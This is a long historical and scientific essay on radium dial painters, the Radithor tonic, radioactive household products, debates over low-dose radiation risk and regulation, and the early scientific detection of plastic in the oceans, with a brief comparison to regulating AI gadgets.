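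The first painter to die was Amelia Maggia, on 12 September 1922. Her doctors blamed syphilis. The next month a physician reported another painter's decaying jaw as phosphorus poisoning, a disease of match workers. State inspectors found no phosphorus in the factory and therefore no breach of the law. But Martin Szamatolski, a chemist who examined the paint for the state, wrote in January 1923 that he believed radium had damaged the jaw. Sharpe, in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*, calls this "an unsupported, but accurate, opinion". Szamatolski's statement is the earliest known to identify the cause, but the state did not act on it. Seven painters had died by the end of 1924, and nobody had autopsied any of them.

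U.S. Radium then brought in three experts from Harvard, Cecil Drinker, Katherine Drinker and William Castle, who visited the factory in April 1924. They found unusual blood in almost everyone, and glowing paint on the women's faces, underclothes and corsets. Sharpe suspects that the glow came from zinc sulphide that had been in sunlight, since the workers added the radium just before use. The Harvard team could not prove that radium was the cause, but in their June 1924 report they considered it the most likely one and recommended precautions.

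Arthur Roeder, the company's president, rejected the finding, blamed an infection from outside the factory and threatened to sue if Cecil Drinker published. He cited an internal report that contradicted Drinker's but refused to show it to him. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), Alice Hamilton, a colleague of the Drinkers, learned in 1925 that the company had given the New Jersey labour department an altered version of their report, which stated that "every girl is in perfect condition". The Drinkers then ignored the threat and published that August, after Roeder had kept their findings from the public for more than a year.

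By then others were reaching the same conclusion. A New York dentist had mentioned "radium jaw" in a footnote in 1924. In May 1925 Hoffman described five dead and twelve living patients to the American Medical Association, and The New York Times ran the headline "New Radium Disease Found".

In June 1925, Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of Essex County, examined the bodies of one of the company's chemists and a painter, and found radioactive material in both. He also detected gamma rays coming from living painters and radon in their breath. When he presented this work in October, he correctly identified the cause but made some mistakes, such as thinking that jaws decayed because specks of paint on the gums encouraged bacteria.

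Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University physiologist hired by U.S. Radium, asked Martland why patients who had radium injections did not lose their jaws. The question was fair, since some patients had received larger doses than many painters. Mild radium therapy delayed recognition of the danger because thousands of apparently healthy patients seemed to show that radium in the body was safe.

In December 1926 Flinn published his opinion that dial painting posed no industrial hazard, although he knew that five painters had died of a cause he could not explain. He changed his mind after a painter in Connecticut, where no one could blame the New Jersey factory, broke her thigh bone without falling and later died. In 1928 he conceded that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble". Flinn, who had no licence to practise medicine, had earlier examined Grace Fryer and told her that her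 health was as good as his own. A vice-president of U.S. Radium was in the room and agreed with him.

Fryer sued in May 1927, and four other women joined her, each asking for $250,000. They settled in June 1928 for $10,000 each, a pension of $600 a year and medical care. The company admitted nothing. In a letter that month, Roeder wrote that "we had a perfect defense", partly because the women had sued too late. Newspapers had reported that the women had about a year to live. The first of the five died in 1929 and the last in 1946.

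The most effective precaution was to stop painters from licking their brushes, which employers did after 1925. When Rowland wrote nearly seventy years later, researchers had found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the industry after 1925. The industry continued without licking, so dependence on the practice was not what had prevented an earlier change. A warning in 1923 would have been easy to act on, and it could have protected many of the women who started work in the next two years.

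### Radithor

William Bailey produced Radithor in East Orange, a few miles from Martland's office, from 1925 until about 1930. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, which draws on the research of the physician Roger Macklis, describes a one-dollar, half-ounce bottle of distilled water containing at least one microcurie each of radium and mesothorium. Bailey sold more than 400,000 bottles at a profit margin of about 400 per cent and guaranteed that the water was "harmless in every respect".

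Bailey had left Harvard without a degree and falsely claimed a doctorate from Vienna. He had been jailed over a car company whose factory was an abandoned sawmill, and fined for false claims about an impotence cure. But he seems to have taken his own radium. When researchers exhumed his body in 1970, it contained 1.1 microcuries of radium. Popular Science's *The radioactive 'miracle water' that killed its believers* says that radium probably caused the bladder cancer that killed him. The measurement shows only that he had taken radium, and bladder cancer is not one of the two cancers that Rowland lists as known to result from radium.

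Some customers consulted a doctor first. A salesman in New York who felt run down asked his doctor about a radium tonic, and the doctor saw no objection. The man then traded his guitar for four cases of Radithor, Time reported in the late 1950s.

In October 1927, officials exhumed Amelia Maggia, a radium dial painter, and found that her bones were highly radioactive. Two months later, Eben Byers, a steel magnate and former amateur golf champion, hurt his arm on a train and began drinking Radithor, a radium tonic, on the advice of Charles Moyar, a Pittsburgh physician. Byers felt invigorated, sent cases to friends and gave some to his racehorses. He stopped in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out. Surgeons later removed most of his jaw, and he died on 31 March 1932, aged 51.

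He probably drank more than the usual estimate of 1,400 bottles. Rowland estimates that he swallowed about 5,000 microcuries of radioactivity in total. At two microcuries a bottle, that makes 2,500 bottles, closer to the three a day for two years that ORAU reports.

There are also three figures for how much radium was in his body. Time reported Flinn's calculation of 36 micrograms in April 1932, and the published autopsy gave 74 microcuries a year later. When researchers measured his remains in 1965, they found 6.1. Radium decays far too slowly to account for the difference, and Rowland accepts the 1965 result. One microcurie is 37,000 becquerels, so:

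- Byers's remains: 6.1 × 37,000 = about 225,000 becquerels
- The limit that an American government committee set in 1941: 0.1 × 37,000 = 3,700 becquerels
- Ratio: 225,000 ÷ 3,700 = about 61

Byers therefore had about 61 times as much radium in his body as the 1941 limit allowed. He would have been more radioactive when he died than in 1965, because almost all the mesothorium had decayed by then. The error in the autopsy figure is a reason for caution about other early measurements, such as the 48 micrograms of radium that scientists reported after examining Maggia in 1927. One of those scientists, Alexander Gettler, later worked on Byers. Sharpe also wrongly calls Maggia's figure five thousand times the permitted amount, when it is about 480 times.

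Moyar insisted that Byers had died of blood diseases that had brought on gout, and said he had drunk as much radium water himself and was perfectly healthy. James Walker, the mayor of New York, was using a device that added radon to his drinking water, and said the week after Byers died, "I won't stop using it." Radon was much less dangerous than Radithor, but the mayor's reaction suggests that a famous death could do little to change a convinced user's mind.

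### Why the law was slow

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly banned false labels. It did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe or that it worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress banned such promises the next year, but only if they were fraudulent, so prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, which would have been difficult if he took radium himself.

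Radithor contained the radium its label promised. Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could show that a bottle held less than he said, and nobody ever did. Under the 1906 Act, selling plain water as Radithor would have put him in more legal trouble than selling radium. The American Medical Association similarly overlooked the danger of radioactivity. From 1916 to 1929, its standard for devices that made radioactive water at home set a minimum strength, to protect customers from weak ones.

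The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against advertising, but Congress had created it to prevent unfair competition. In May 1931 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a slimming remedy, that the commission could not stop a misleading advertisement unless it harmed competing businesses. The commission's case against Bailey might have failed on the same ground, but he did not contest it after Byers testified. On 19 December 1931 the commission ordered him to stop claiming that Radithor was harmless or had therapeutic value.

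Bailey had probably stopped making Radithor by early 1931, before this order, which is sometimes described as the product's end. The order restricted what he could say about Radithor but did not forbid anyone to sell radium. He soon had three more companies selling radioactive goods, and later blamed their failure on the Depression.

The painters had a different legal problem. New Jersey paid compensation only for diseases on an official list. The state added radium poisoning in 1926, but only for new cases, and only if the worker became disabled within five months of leaving the job. Fryer had left in 1920 and fell ill about two years later. Anyone who wanted to sue instead had two years from the injury, and a federal court confirmed in 1936 that this limit applied even to a painter who had not known the paint was harmful. Legislators had written these rules with accidents in mind, so the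 rules excluded nearly everyone with a disease that takes years to appear.

In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration asked Congress for a stronger law and put Radithor in an exhibition of dangerous products that reporters called the "Chamber of Horrors". *The Great Radium Scandal* (Macklis, 1993) and *Radioactive Cure-alls* (Carter, 2018) both credit the Byers case with helping to bring in modern regulation of radioactive materials. The case probably did help, but Congress did not act on medicines until 1938, after a different disaster persuaded it. In the autumn of 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people within weeks.

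The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also covered cosmetics and medical devices, and prosecutors no longer had to prove intent to deceive. A separate law that year let the FTC protect consumers directly. A short safety test of the kind common in 1938 would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was dangerous, but Radithor might well have passed, since it made Byers feel better for about two years.

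### Who knew, and when

Historians disagree about how much blame U.S. Radium deserves. Sharpe concludes that neither the company, its workers, nor the medical profession knew how dangerous radium was. Kovarik and Neuzil write that nobody knew "except the owners" and scientists familiar with its effects.

Sharpe is closer to the truth about swallowed radium for the years before 1922. Sabin von Sochocky, who developed the luminous paint and helped found the company, died of radium poisoning himself in 1928. Sellers and doctors who drank radium or injected it were not hiding a danger they understood. But they put it into people knowing that it destroyed living tissue, and they had less excuse than their customers for not finding out what it would do in the body over many years.

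U.S. Radium could not credibly claim ignorance from June 1924, when its president had a report pointing to radium from experts he had chosen himself. He suppressed it. The state of New Jersey had received a similar warning from Szamatolski more than a year earlier. In July 1925, after about three years of illness, Fryer first heard from a doctor that her old job might be to blame.

Secrecy was no longer the main problem after 1925. Martland had published his findings and newspapers had covered them, yet Bailey went on to sell hundreds of thousands of bottles of his tonic. His customers may not have seen a connection between factory workers who licked paint and a tonic that a doctor recommended. Few people could have checked for themselves, because knowledge of how to measure radium accurately was "in the hands of a very few" scientists, according to *The National Bureau of Standards and the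 Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2021).

A duty to publish safety reports would have helped the painters in 1924, but Byers started drinking Radithor after the essential facts were public. To protect him, someone would have needed the power to take Radithor off the market.

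## How dangerous radioactive household goods were

Radithor was far more dangerous than most of the radioactive products people kept at home. In Scientific American's *7 "Hot" Products*, the health physicist Paul Frame, who curates ORAU's collection of radioactive products, says that for most products the consumer's dose was "fairly small and the risk nonexistent". The doses were small, but scientists still dispute whether such doses carry a tiny risk or none.

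Doses are easier to compare in sieverts. A dose in sieverts is the dose in grays adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs that receive it. The type matters because alpha particles do more damage than X-rays for the same energy. The average American gets about 3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays. American rules allow a radiation worker up to 50 millisieverts a year.

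### What reached the customer

A luminous clock, a modern smoke detector and a bottle of Radithor can each contain a microcurie or two of radioactive material, but only Radithor was sold as a drink.

Some "radium" goods contained no radium, so they could not irradiate anyone. American companies put the word on butter and condoms because it was fashionable. A fake radium remedy could still do harm if it kept a sick person away from a doctor, but it was safer than a genuine one.

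Uranium gave some tableware an orange-red glaze. Gram for gram, radium is about a million times more radioactive than uranium, as the A.C. Gilbert Heritage Society points out, so about three grams of uranium match the activity of one bottle of Radithor. The glaze on a large red plate could contain that much, but nearly all of it stays there. Acidic food can dissolve a little uranium, which is also poisonous to the kidneys, and the US Environmental Protection Agency advises people not to eat from such plates.

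A luminous clock exposed its owner to gamma rays, which pass through glass. A clock containing one microcurie of radium, a metre from the pillow, gives a sleeper about 0.008 microsieverts an hour. At eight hours a night, that adds up to about 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of the natural dose.

Radium tonics were the exception. Rowland wrote that the only people who had suffered serious consequences were dial workers, medical patients, people who dosed themselves and a few radium chemists. One of his cases was a boy whose father, a physician, gave the family a daily glass of radium water as a tonic. The boy drank it between the ages of six and eight, and developed cancer in the bone behind his ear 52 years after he started.

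The number of radioactive products sold was a poor measure of the danger, because a few hundred thousand bottles of radioactive tonic could do more harm to their buyers than millions of radioactive clocks.

### The shoe-fitting fluoroscope

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was an X-ray machine that gave off radiation only while it was running. It contained nothing radioactive, though it often appears in lists of radioactive products. Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, showed one at a shoe retailers' convention in 1920. Oak Ridge Associated Universities' *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)* describes a wooden cabinet in which customers stood almost directly on top of the X-ray tube, separated from it by a millimetre of aluminium. The child, the parent and the salesperson each had a viewer that showed the bones of the child's feet inside the shoes. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 machines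 in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

The doses were much larger than those from a clock. In the late 1940s, inspectors measured 7 to 14 roentgens (an old unit of X-ray exposure), or roughly 0.07 to 0.14 grays, at the feet during a typical 20-second viewing. The pelvis received 0.3 to 1.7 millisieverts, as much as someone would get from sleeping beside the clock for 15 to 85 years.

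Radiation also leaked into the shop. Measurements published in 1950 averaged 0.114 roentgens an hour at five feet. A clerk who stood there for 20 viewings a day, 300 days a year, would have received about 38 millisieverts a year, three-quarters of today's limit for radiation workers. Many clerks also put their hands in the beam to squeeze the shoe.

In 1946 the American Standards Association set a limit of 2 roentgens to the feet per five-second viewing and no more than 12 viewings a year for a child. More than 60 per cent of the machines that inspectors tested exceeded the dose limit. Even a machine that complied could deliver 8 roentgens at the usual 20-second setting. In September 1949 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles about the machines, one reporting measurements and the other warning of "potential dangers" from uncontrolled use.

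Manufacturers faced different rules in different states, so they asked an association of government industrial hygienists for a single standard. The association issued one in 1950. Its limits were meant to protect children, but they also helped sell the machines, because manufacturers could advertise their compliance. In an advertisement from about that time, one company told parents that its machine met the existing standards and had a parenting magazine's seal of commendation.

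By the early 1950s several professional bodies, including the American College of Radiology, had warned against continued use of shoe-store X-ray machines. Washington, D.C. restricted them to licensed physiotherapists, Massachusetts later restricted them to physicians, and Pennsylvania banned them in 1957. ORAU thinks these rules and pressure from insurers had ended their use in the United States by 1960, while Cincinnati Museum Center's *An X-Ray at the Shoe Store* (2019) says they disappeared in the late 1960s. The United States never banned them nationally, according to Healio (2008). Some shops in Britain and Canada used them until at least 1970.

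ORAU reports no known injuries to customers from shoe-fitting X-ray machines. That is weak evidence of safety, because a cancer that appeared thirty years later would look like any other, and shoe shops had no reason to record their fittings. Among staff, a saleswoman who had used the machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed inflamed skin on her hands, and a shoe model was burned so badly that surgeons amputated her leg.

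Shoe stores did not need the fluoroscope. Clerks could measure feet without it, and salespeople in at least one survey regarded it as a gimmick. Even so, the first state ban came eight years after the 1949 articles, which shows that a product can stay on sale after a warning even when few people would miss it.

### The Gilbert Atomic Energy Lab

In 1950 the A. C. Gilbert Company, best known for Erector construction sets, introduced a toy nuclear laboratory. The Eli Whitney Museum's *Gilbert Catalog* prices it at $49.50, well over $600 in 2026 money. According to Oak Ridge Associated Universities' *Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab (1950-1951)*, the set contained four types of uranium ore, several small radiation sources, a Geiger counter and a cloud chamber, in which alpha particles leave visible trails of mist. It also included a comic book about splitting the atom and a government manual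 on prospecting for uranium.

The manual was serious, since the American government wanted uranium for bombs and had offered $10,000 to anyone who discovered a rich deposit. The government was also promoting peaceful uses of the atom, and in 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Gilbert's 1951 catalogue called the lab "possibly the greatest educational toy of all time" and recommended it as preparation for a career in nuclear physics. An earlier kit from the American Basic Science Club contained radium as well as uranium.

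Gilbert sold fewer than 5,000 labs and dropped the product in 1951, apparently because it cost too much. The record does not support the lab's later nickname, "the world's most dangerous toy", which the Department of Energy's *Holiday Toy Shopping During the 1950s Looked a Bit Different* (2021) repeats. Lawn darts, for example, killed at least three American children before the government banned them in 1988.

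The Griffin Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago, which owns one of the kits, says a Geiger counter now shows radiation levels similar to those from cosmic rays. This is good evidence that the ore was only mildly radioactive, because uranium has hardly decayed since 1950. It is little evidence about the other sources. For example, the polonium-210 used in the cloud chamber has a half-life of 138 days, so practically none of the original is left.

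One modern estimate compares a child's exposure, if the samples stayed in their containers, to a day's ultraviolet light from the sun. The comparison is rough because ultraviolet light does not reach the internal organs. A child who opened the containers and swallowed some of the material could have received a much larger dose, as with radium paint.

### Rowland's count of bone cancers

The best evidence about radium inside the body comes from the American studies that Rowland reviewed, which ended in 1993. Scientists measured the radium in 2,383 exposed people, about four-fifths of them dial workers, and exhumed more than 100 bodies to do so. Of the 2,383, 64 developed bone sarcoma, a cancer that starts in bone, and 32 developed cancer in the sinuses or in the air cells of the bone behind the ear.

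Rowland ranked the people by how much radium had entered their blood. He counted each microcurie of mesothorium as 2.5 microcuries of radium, because mesothorium was more likely to cause bone sarcoma. None of the 2,101 people with the lowest intakes had the disease. The next person in the ranking, with an intake of about 100 microcuries, was a dial painter who had started work in 1918 and was diagnosed with bone sarcoma in 1981. All 64 sarcomas were among the 282 people with the highest intakes, 23 per cent of whom had one.

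A similar calculation for Radithor gives some idea of what 100 microcuries means. A bottle held one microcurie each of radium and mesothorium, and the gut absorbs about a fifth:

- Intake from one bottle: (1 + 2.5) × 0.2 = 0.7 microcuries
- Bottles needed for 100 microcuries: 100 ÷ 0.7 = about 140

Eben Byers drank many times that number. The owner of a one-microcurie clock would have to swallow the paint from about 500 of them.

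The physicist Robley Evans, who led the early studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the dose to the skeleton instead. In 1974 he reported no tumours among 503 people who had received less than 10 grays and 19 tumours among 67 suitable cases above that level. He called 10 grays a "practical threshold". When Argonne later recalculated the doses, two cancers of the head fell below it, including that of the boy who drank radium water. His calculated dose was 1.9 grays, which is an underestimate because a growing child's bones shed radium quickly.

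Rowland thought the most important finding might be that most of the exposed people lived as long as their neighbours and seemed just as healthy. Some of the worst affected early dial painters died too soon to enter the survival studies, but the finding is still strong evidence that small amounts of radium did not inevitably destroy a person's health.

### Why the count does not settle the dispute over low doses

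A dose-response relation describes how the chance or severity of harm changes with the amount of exposure. For radiation and cancer, most regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds to the risk in proportion to its size. A threshold model assumes that doses below a certain level add no risk.

The difference between the linear and threshold models matters most for products like clocks. If ten million people each receive 0.02 millisieverts a year, their combined annual dose is 200 sieverts. At the commonly used figure of a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the linear model predicts ten eventual deaths from each year's exposure, while a threshold model predicts none. The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against using such calculations to predict deaths, because the uncertainty at tiny doses is so large. No study could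 detect the ten deaths, since about two million of the ten million people would die of cancer anyway.

The absence of bone sarcomas among Rowland's 2,101 people seems to favour a threshold, but the true risk could still be as high as about one in 700. When researchers see no cases among n people, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A one-in-700 risk would be easy to miss in the radium studies and would cause about 14,000 cancers among ten million people.

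Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same data. In 1970 S. G. Goss calculated that a linear model predicted 3.4 tumours among 406 people with lower doses, but none had occurred. If the model was right, the chance of this was 3.1 per cent, which Goss thought too high to reject the model. Many scientists would have rejected it, since 5 per cent is a common cut-off. A year later John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin concluded that the data neither supported a threshold nor ruled out a linear relation. Evans replied that their particular line fitted so badly that the odds of such a mismatch by chance were less than one in 200 million. His test was strong evidence against that line, but a shallower one might have fitted better.

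A steep curve does not have to include a threshold. After the doses were revised, Rowland could fit the bone sarcomas with a curve in which risk rises with the 3.15th power of the intake. On that curve, a tenth of the intake carries about one fourteen-hundredth of the risk, which looks like zero in a group this small. A curve with a threshold at 79 microcuries also fitted, and he concluded that for bone sarcoma "a threshold hypothesis is as good as any other". *Bone sarcoma in humans induced by radium* (1996), an Argonne paper, went further and said that the disease now appeared to have a threshold. There were too few head cancers to show which curve was right, and a straight line fitted them adequately.

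Even the dose estimates are provisional. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025) describes a new study of 3,276 dial workers that uses modern methods. One painter's official dose depends on a 1974 measurement of the radon in her breath, which may be inaccurate, according to a note in her file, because her face was partly paralysed. Nearly all the workers have now died, so the new study can cover their whole lives, which Rowland could not do.

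A threshold for bone sarcoma would also not prove there is one for other cancers. Radium irradiates bone with alpha particles for decades, while most radiation workers receive gamma rays from outside the body. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) followed 167,003 British radiation workers for an average of 32 years. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by about 2.8 per cent for every 100 millisieverts of exposure, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 5.3 per cent. This is good evidence of risk at doses well below those that made dial painters ill, but it cannot show what happens at a fiftieth of a millisievert.

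Some critics of the linear model think low doses are harmless because the body repairs the damage, or even that they are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. Jack Devanney argues that the model cannot explain why Byers felt well for so long while taking such large doses. But the model predicts the chance of a later cancer, not how soon a person will feel ill. Advocates of hormesis cite places with high natural radiation and low cancer rates. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, a sympathetic review, concedes that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town where people seemed to have less cancer than average. A later study found no difference in cancer between residents with high and low radon levels in their homes.

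### American rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear materials in the United States, to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. The order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. It also told the commission to reconsider the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires a company already below the legal limit to reduce doses further where reasonable.

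In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. It kept the model again in a rule it proposed in July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The commission found no scientific consensus that a threshold exists, and cited an analysis suggesting that any threshold could be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

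The commission proposes to drop ALARA. Companies would have to take specified precautions as doses approached the limits. The main limits would stay the same, but a company could apply for a higher limit for the public in particular cases. The commission argues that ALARA has led companies to spend heavily on trivial dose reductions, and it estimates that the new rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) calls the proposal a surrender to political pressure. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more nuclear power, supports keeping the linear model but has concerns about other parts of the rule, according to McGuire. Speakers at a meeting that AIP covered expected the final rules in November 2026.

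In the proposal, the commission still holds that every dose carries some risk, but it has changed its view of how much effort a small risk deserves. These positions are compatible because a risk can exist and still be too small to be worth paying to reduce.

### Useful and frivolous uses

Thousands of pointless products could each stay below a dose limit, so radiation protection has a separate rule for whether a product should exist. This rule, the justification principle, allows a use of radiation only if its benefit outweighs its harm. The international version is in the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

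The IAEA's standards bar companies from deliberately adding radioactive substances to food, drinks or cosmetics, which would exclude Radithor. They also bar "frivolous" uses in products such as toys and jewellery. A radioactive ring might give its owner a smaller dose than a long flight, but even a tiny risk is hard to justify when ordinary pigments and crystals can make a ring attractive without radiation.

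American rules on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can make paint or gas tubes glow, depend on the product's purpose. Companies may use it in watches but generally not in toys or adornments. British shops sell tritium key rings, which American regulators treat as frivolous. The doses are tiny, so the disagreement is about whether making keys easier to find in the dark is a real benefit.

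The Gilbert lab is a harder case because it had some educational value. A regulator could reasonably allow its radioactive sources in a classroom, where a teacher keeps them locked up, but ban them in toys.

Smoke detectors pass much more easily. In the common ionisation type, about a microcurie of americium-241 gives off alpha particles, which knock electrons off the air molecules between two metal plates and allow the air to carry a small electric current. Smoke reduces this current, which triggers the alarm. The plastic case stops the alpha particles. The NRC has estimated that two detectors give a household less than 0.00002 millisieverts a year, about a thousandth of the dose from the bedside clock. In American house fires, the death rate is less than half as high in homes with working smoke alarms. Early warning saves lives, though part of that difference may come from other habits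 of people who maintain their alarms.

Photoelectric smoke detectors, which use light and contain nothing radioactive, make the case for using americium in ionisation detectors less clear. They generally respond faster to smouldering fires, while ionisation detectors respond faster to flames. If a photoelectric detector did everything as well for the same price, there would be no reason to use americium. A radioactive product can stop being justified when a better alternative appears, as happened with radium paint.

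The calculation also has to include the people who make the product. A radium clock might have passed a test that counted only its owner's dose, even though the work of making such clocks killed dial painters.

### A test without a unit of harm

Regulators can apply the justification principle to radiation partly because the sievert puts different exposures on one scale. They can add the dose from an X-ray to the dose from radon and roughly convert the total into a chance of cancer. There is no similar unit for AI gadgets. Researchers can count the hours that someone uses a pendant or a talking toy, but they do not know whether two hours do twice as much harm as one, or whether they do any harm at all. There is also no agreed way to add a loss of privacy to a loss of skill.

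Some parts of the test do not need a unit of measurement. Regulators reject radioactive jewellery without calculating the dose from each ring, because the benefit is slight and there are easy substitutes. They could similarly ask the maker of an AI gadget to state its purpose, show that it serves that purpose, and explain why a less intrusive design would not work as well. A pendant that records all day to provide an occasional reminder might fail the test if one that records only when the user presses a button would be good enough.

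This would work best for products with little benefit. It would help much less with a device that reads signs to a blind person but also records strangers, because both the benefit and the possible harm are substantial. Officials would have to weigh them without a common scale, and their own tastes could easily decide the outcome. The disagreement over key rings suggests that personal taste affects such decisions even when there is a unit of measurement.

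A provisional unit might help, but it could also hide harm. Before doctors adopted the roentgen in 1928, many measured X-ray doses by comparing them with the dose that reddened skin. This helped them avoid burns but was no use for detecting radium in bone. If regulators measured AI gadgets only by hours of use, they could similarly miss harm that depends on what the gadgets say.

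## Why early signs of plastic pollution did not stop it

In 1972, scientists reported in *Science* that they had found plastic in the open Atlantic, and they predicted that the pollution would grow. The world had then made only about 3 per cent of the plastic it has made to date, and annual output has since risen about tenfold. Radium tonics disappeared within a few years of Eben Byers's death, but this early warning about plastic had almost no effect on how much of it people used.

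### A market for throwaway goods

The armed forces were the first large customer for synthetic plastics. During the Second World War, nylon went into parachutes and ropes, acrylic into aircraft windows, and polyethylene into the insulation of radar cables. According to the journalist Susan Freinkel's *Plastic* (2011), American plastics output nearly quadrupled, from 213 million pounds in 1939 to 818 million in 1945. *Production, use, and fate of all plastics ever made* (Geyer, Jambeck and Law, 2017) found little use outside the military before the war ended. Plastics companies therefore had large factories in 1945 but had lost their main buyer.

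Many plastic goods, such as toys, buckets and tableware, lasted for years, so a household soon had enough of them. Throwaway goods have to be bought again and again. A family that empties one plastic tub a day gets through about 3,650 in ten years, which is as long as a single plastic bowl might last.

In August 1955 *Life* magazine published a photograph headed "Throwaway Living", in which a couple and a child throw up their arms as disposable household goods fall around them. According to the caption, the objects would take 40 hours to clean. Many of them were paper or aluminium foil, so although writers on plastic often treat the picture as the start of the problem, it is better evidence that Americans were already getting used to disposable goods. Plastic companies could then exploit that habit.

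Lloyd Stouffer, the editor of the trade magazine *Modern Packaging*, urged the plastics industry to make disposable packaging. In 1956 he told a conference of the Society of the Plastics Industry, the American trade association, that the future of plastics was in the trash can. He reasoned that people would have to keep replacing packages they used only once, so the industry could sell billions of them. In 1963 he congratulated the industry on filling dumps and incinerators with plastic bottles and tubes, and on convincing people that no plastic package was too good to throw away.

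In the late 1950s families kept the thin polyethylene bags that came from the dry cleaner and reused them, for example to cover mattresses. By the end of 1959 about 80 small children had suffocated in them. Facing proposals to ban the bags, the industry paid for a national campaign telling people not to keep them. The campaign was a sensible response to a danger that was immediate and easy to trace, but it also taught people who had been reusing plastic to throw it away.

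Even so, much of today's dependence on plastic packaging came later. Nathaniel Wyeth, an engineer at DuPont, patented a plastic bottle strong enough for fizzy drinks in 1973, and large American supermarket chains began switching to plastic carrier bags in 1982. A government could have discouraged both at little cost in 1972, because shops were still managing without them.

### What scientists found in the sea

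The first signs of plastic pollution came from birds. In 1966 the American biologists Karl Kenyon and Eugene Kridler examined 100 dead albatross chicks on a remote Hawaiian reef and found plastic in 74 of them, including bottle caps and toys. They published the result in 1969. It showed that plastic had reached one of the most isolated places on earth, but it didn't show that plastic had killed the chicks, since albatrosses also swallow pumice and floating nuts.

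Edward Carpenter, a biologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, found plastic while collecting small animals that live among floating seaweed. He and his colleague Kenneth Smith then counted and weighed every piece in their nets. According to the institution's magazine, *Oceanus*, they used the research ship *Atlantis II* to tow a net one metre wide at the mouth along the surface of the western Sargasso Sea, a region of the Atlantic where currents gather floating material. They divided the number of pieces by the area the net had swept to calculate the density, which ranged from 50 to 12,000 pieces per square kilometre and was highest at about the latitude of North Carolina.

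In *Plastics on the Sargasso Sea Surface* (1972), Carpenter and Smith reported an average of 3,500 pieces of plastic per square kilometre, weighing 290 grams in total, about as much as a dozen small, empty soft-drink bottles. A net one metre wide would catch three or four pieces per kilometre of towing. Many were pellets a few millimetres across, the form in which factories buy raw plastic. Carpenter and Smith wrote that rising production, with waste disposal as it was, would "undoubtedly lead to increases" in the number of particles.

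In November, a second paper, *Polystyrene Spherules in Coastal Waters* (Carpenter, Anderson and colleagues, 1972), described beads about half a millimetre wide that were abundant off southern New England. The beads carried polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic industrial chemicals apparently absorbed from the seawater. Eight of the 14 fish species the researchers examined had eaten the beads, and the researchers warned that the beads might block the intestines of small fish.

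Others soon found plastic in the Pacific. On a voyage in August 1972, scientists watching from the deck counted 53 man-made objects in 8.2 hours, more than half of them plastic. According to Science News' *Setting sail into a plastic sea*, they roughly estimated that 5 to 35 million plastic bottles were adrift in the North Pacific. The voyage took place 25 years before the usual date for the discovery of the Great Pacific Garbage Patch.

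Carpenter has recalled that a representative of the Society of the Plastics Industry came to Woods Hole to question him after the first paper, and that he found the visit intimidating. He published the second paper anyway. Because this account rests on one man's memory, it is much weaker evidence of suppression than Arthur Roeder's threat to sue Cecil Drinker over the radium report. The industry's main public measure against lost pellets was Operation Clean Sweep, a voluntary programme started in 1991. The European Union adopted binding rules on pellet spills in 2025, 53 years after Carpenter and Smith described the pellets.

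The early papers showed that plastic was in the sea but contained very little about the harm it did. Their prediction that concentrations would rise also proved hard to confirm. *Plastic Accumulation in the North Atlantic Subtropical Gyre*, published in 2010, reports on 6,136 net tows between 1986 and 2008. More than 60 per cent caught plastic, but in the area with the highest concentration there was no increase over the period, although plastic production was growing fast. A reader at the time could have taken this as a sign that the problem had levelled off.

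Richard Thompson, a marine biologist at the University of Plymouth, had already suggested where some of the missing plastic might be. For *Lost at Sea: Where Is All the Plastic?* (2004), he and his colleagues collected sediment from beaches, estuaries and the seabed near Plymouth and used salty water to float off the lighter particles. They shone infrared light on any that did not look natural, because each polymer absorbs its own pattern of wavelengths. About a third of these particles were synthetic polymers. Many were fibres about a fiftieth of a millimetre wide, far too thin for most nets to catch reliably.

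The team also examined plankton samples that ships had collected between Scotland and Iceland since the 1960s. Plastic was significantly more common in samples from the 1980s and 1990s than in samples from the 1960s and 1970s. In aquariums, barnacles, lugworms and small crustaceans ate plastic particles within days. Thompson's paper made "microplastics" a common term and started a large field of research, including the work on human health. The paper did not show that the particles had injured any animal, so anyone who wanted to wait before acting still had a reason to.

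### How much plastic there is

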